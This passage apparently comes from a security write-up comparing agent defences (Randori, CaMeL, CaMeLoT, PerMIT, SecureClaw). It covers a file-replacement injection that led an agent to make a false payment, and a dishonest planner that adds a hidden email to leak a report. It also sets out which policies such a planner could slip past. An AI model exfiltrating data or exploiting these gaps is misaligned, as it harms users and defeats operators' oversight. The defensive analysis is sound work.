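Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded across three models, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent made the payment using the false details. Tracking the source of the payment details can't reveal that they are false, and blocking all payments based on files would make the user's task impossible. Garby and colleagues found similar failures in the published results of three other systems, including CaMeL.

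### What if the planner has aims of its own?

Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted text protects the planner from hostile instructions, but it does little against a planner that pursues its own aims, because the planner writes the program. If a user asks it to send Bob a report, it could add a second email that sends the report to an outside account. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee would still hold, since no untrusted text had changed the plan. Only CaMeL's policies could block the second email.

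Policies written to stop injections may miss a dishonest planner. CaMeLoT treats any value the planner writes directly into the program as trusted, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient would accept an address the planner chose. A rule that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the report would reject it. PerMIT is stricter about sensitive tools, because an address the planner makes up must pass the gate unless it exactly matches something the user typed or approved. In Randori, a dishonest planner could mark any untrusted value as acceptable, unless the operator restricts or turns off that option.

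SecureClaw's threat model includes an entirely hostile agent, but the executor will still carry out anything the policy allows. An operator who distrusts the planner should therefore write rules about specific recipients, files and amounts, and keep the rules and the interpreter where the planner's commands cannot change them.
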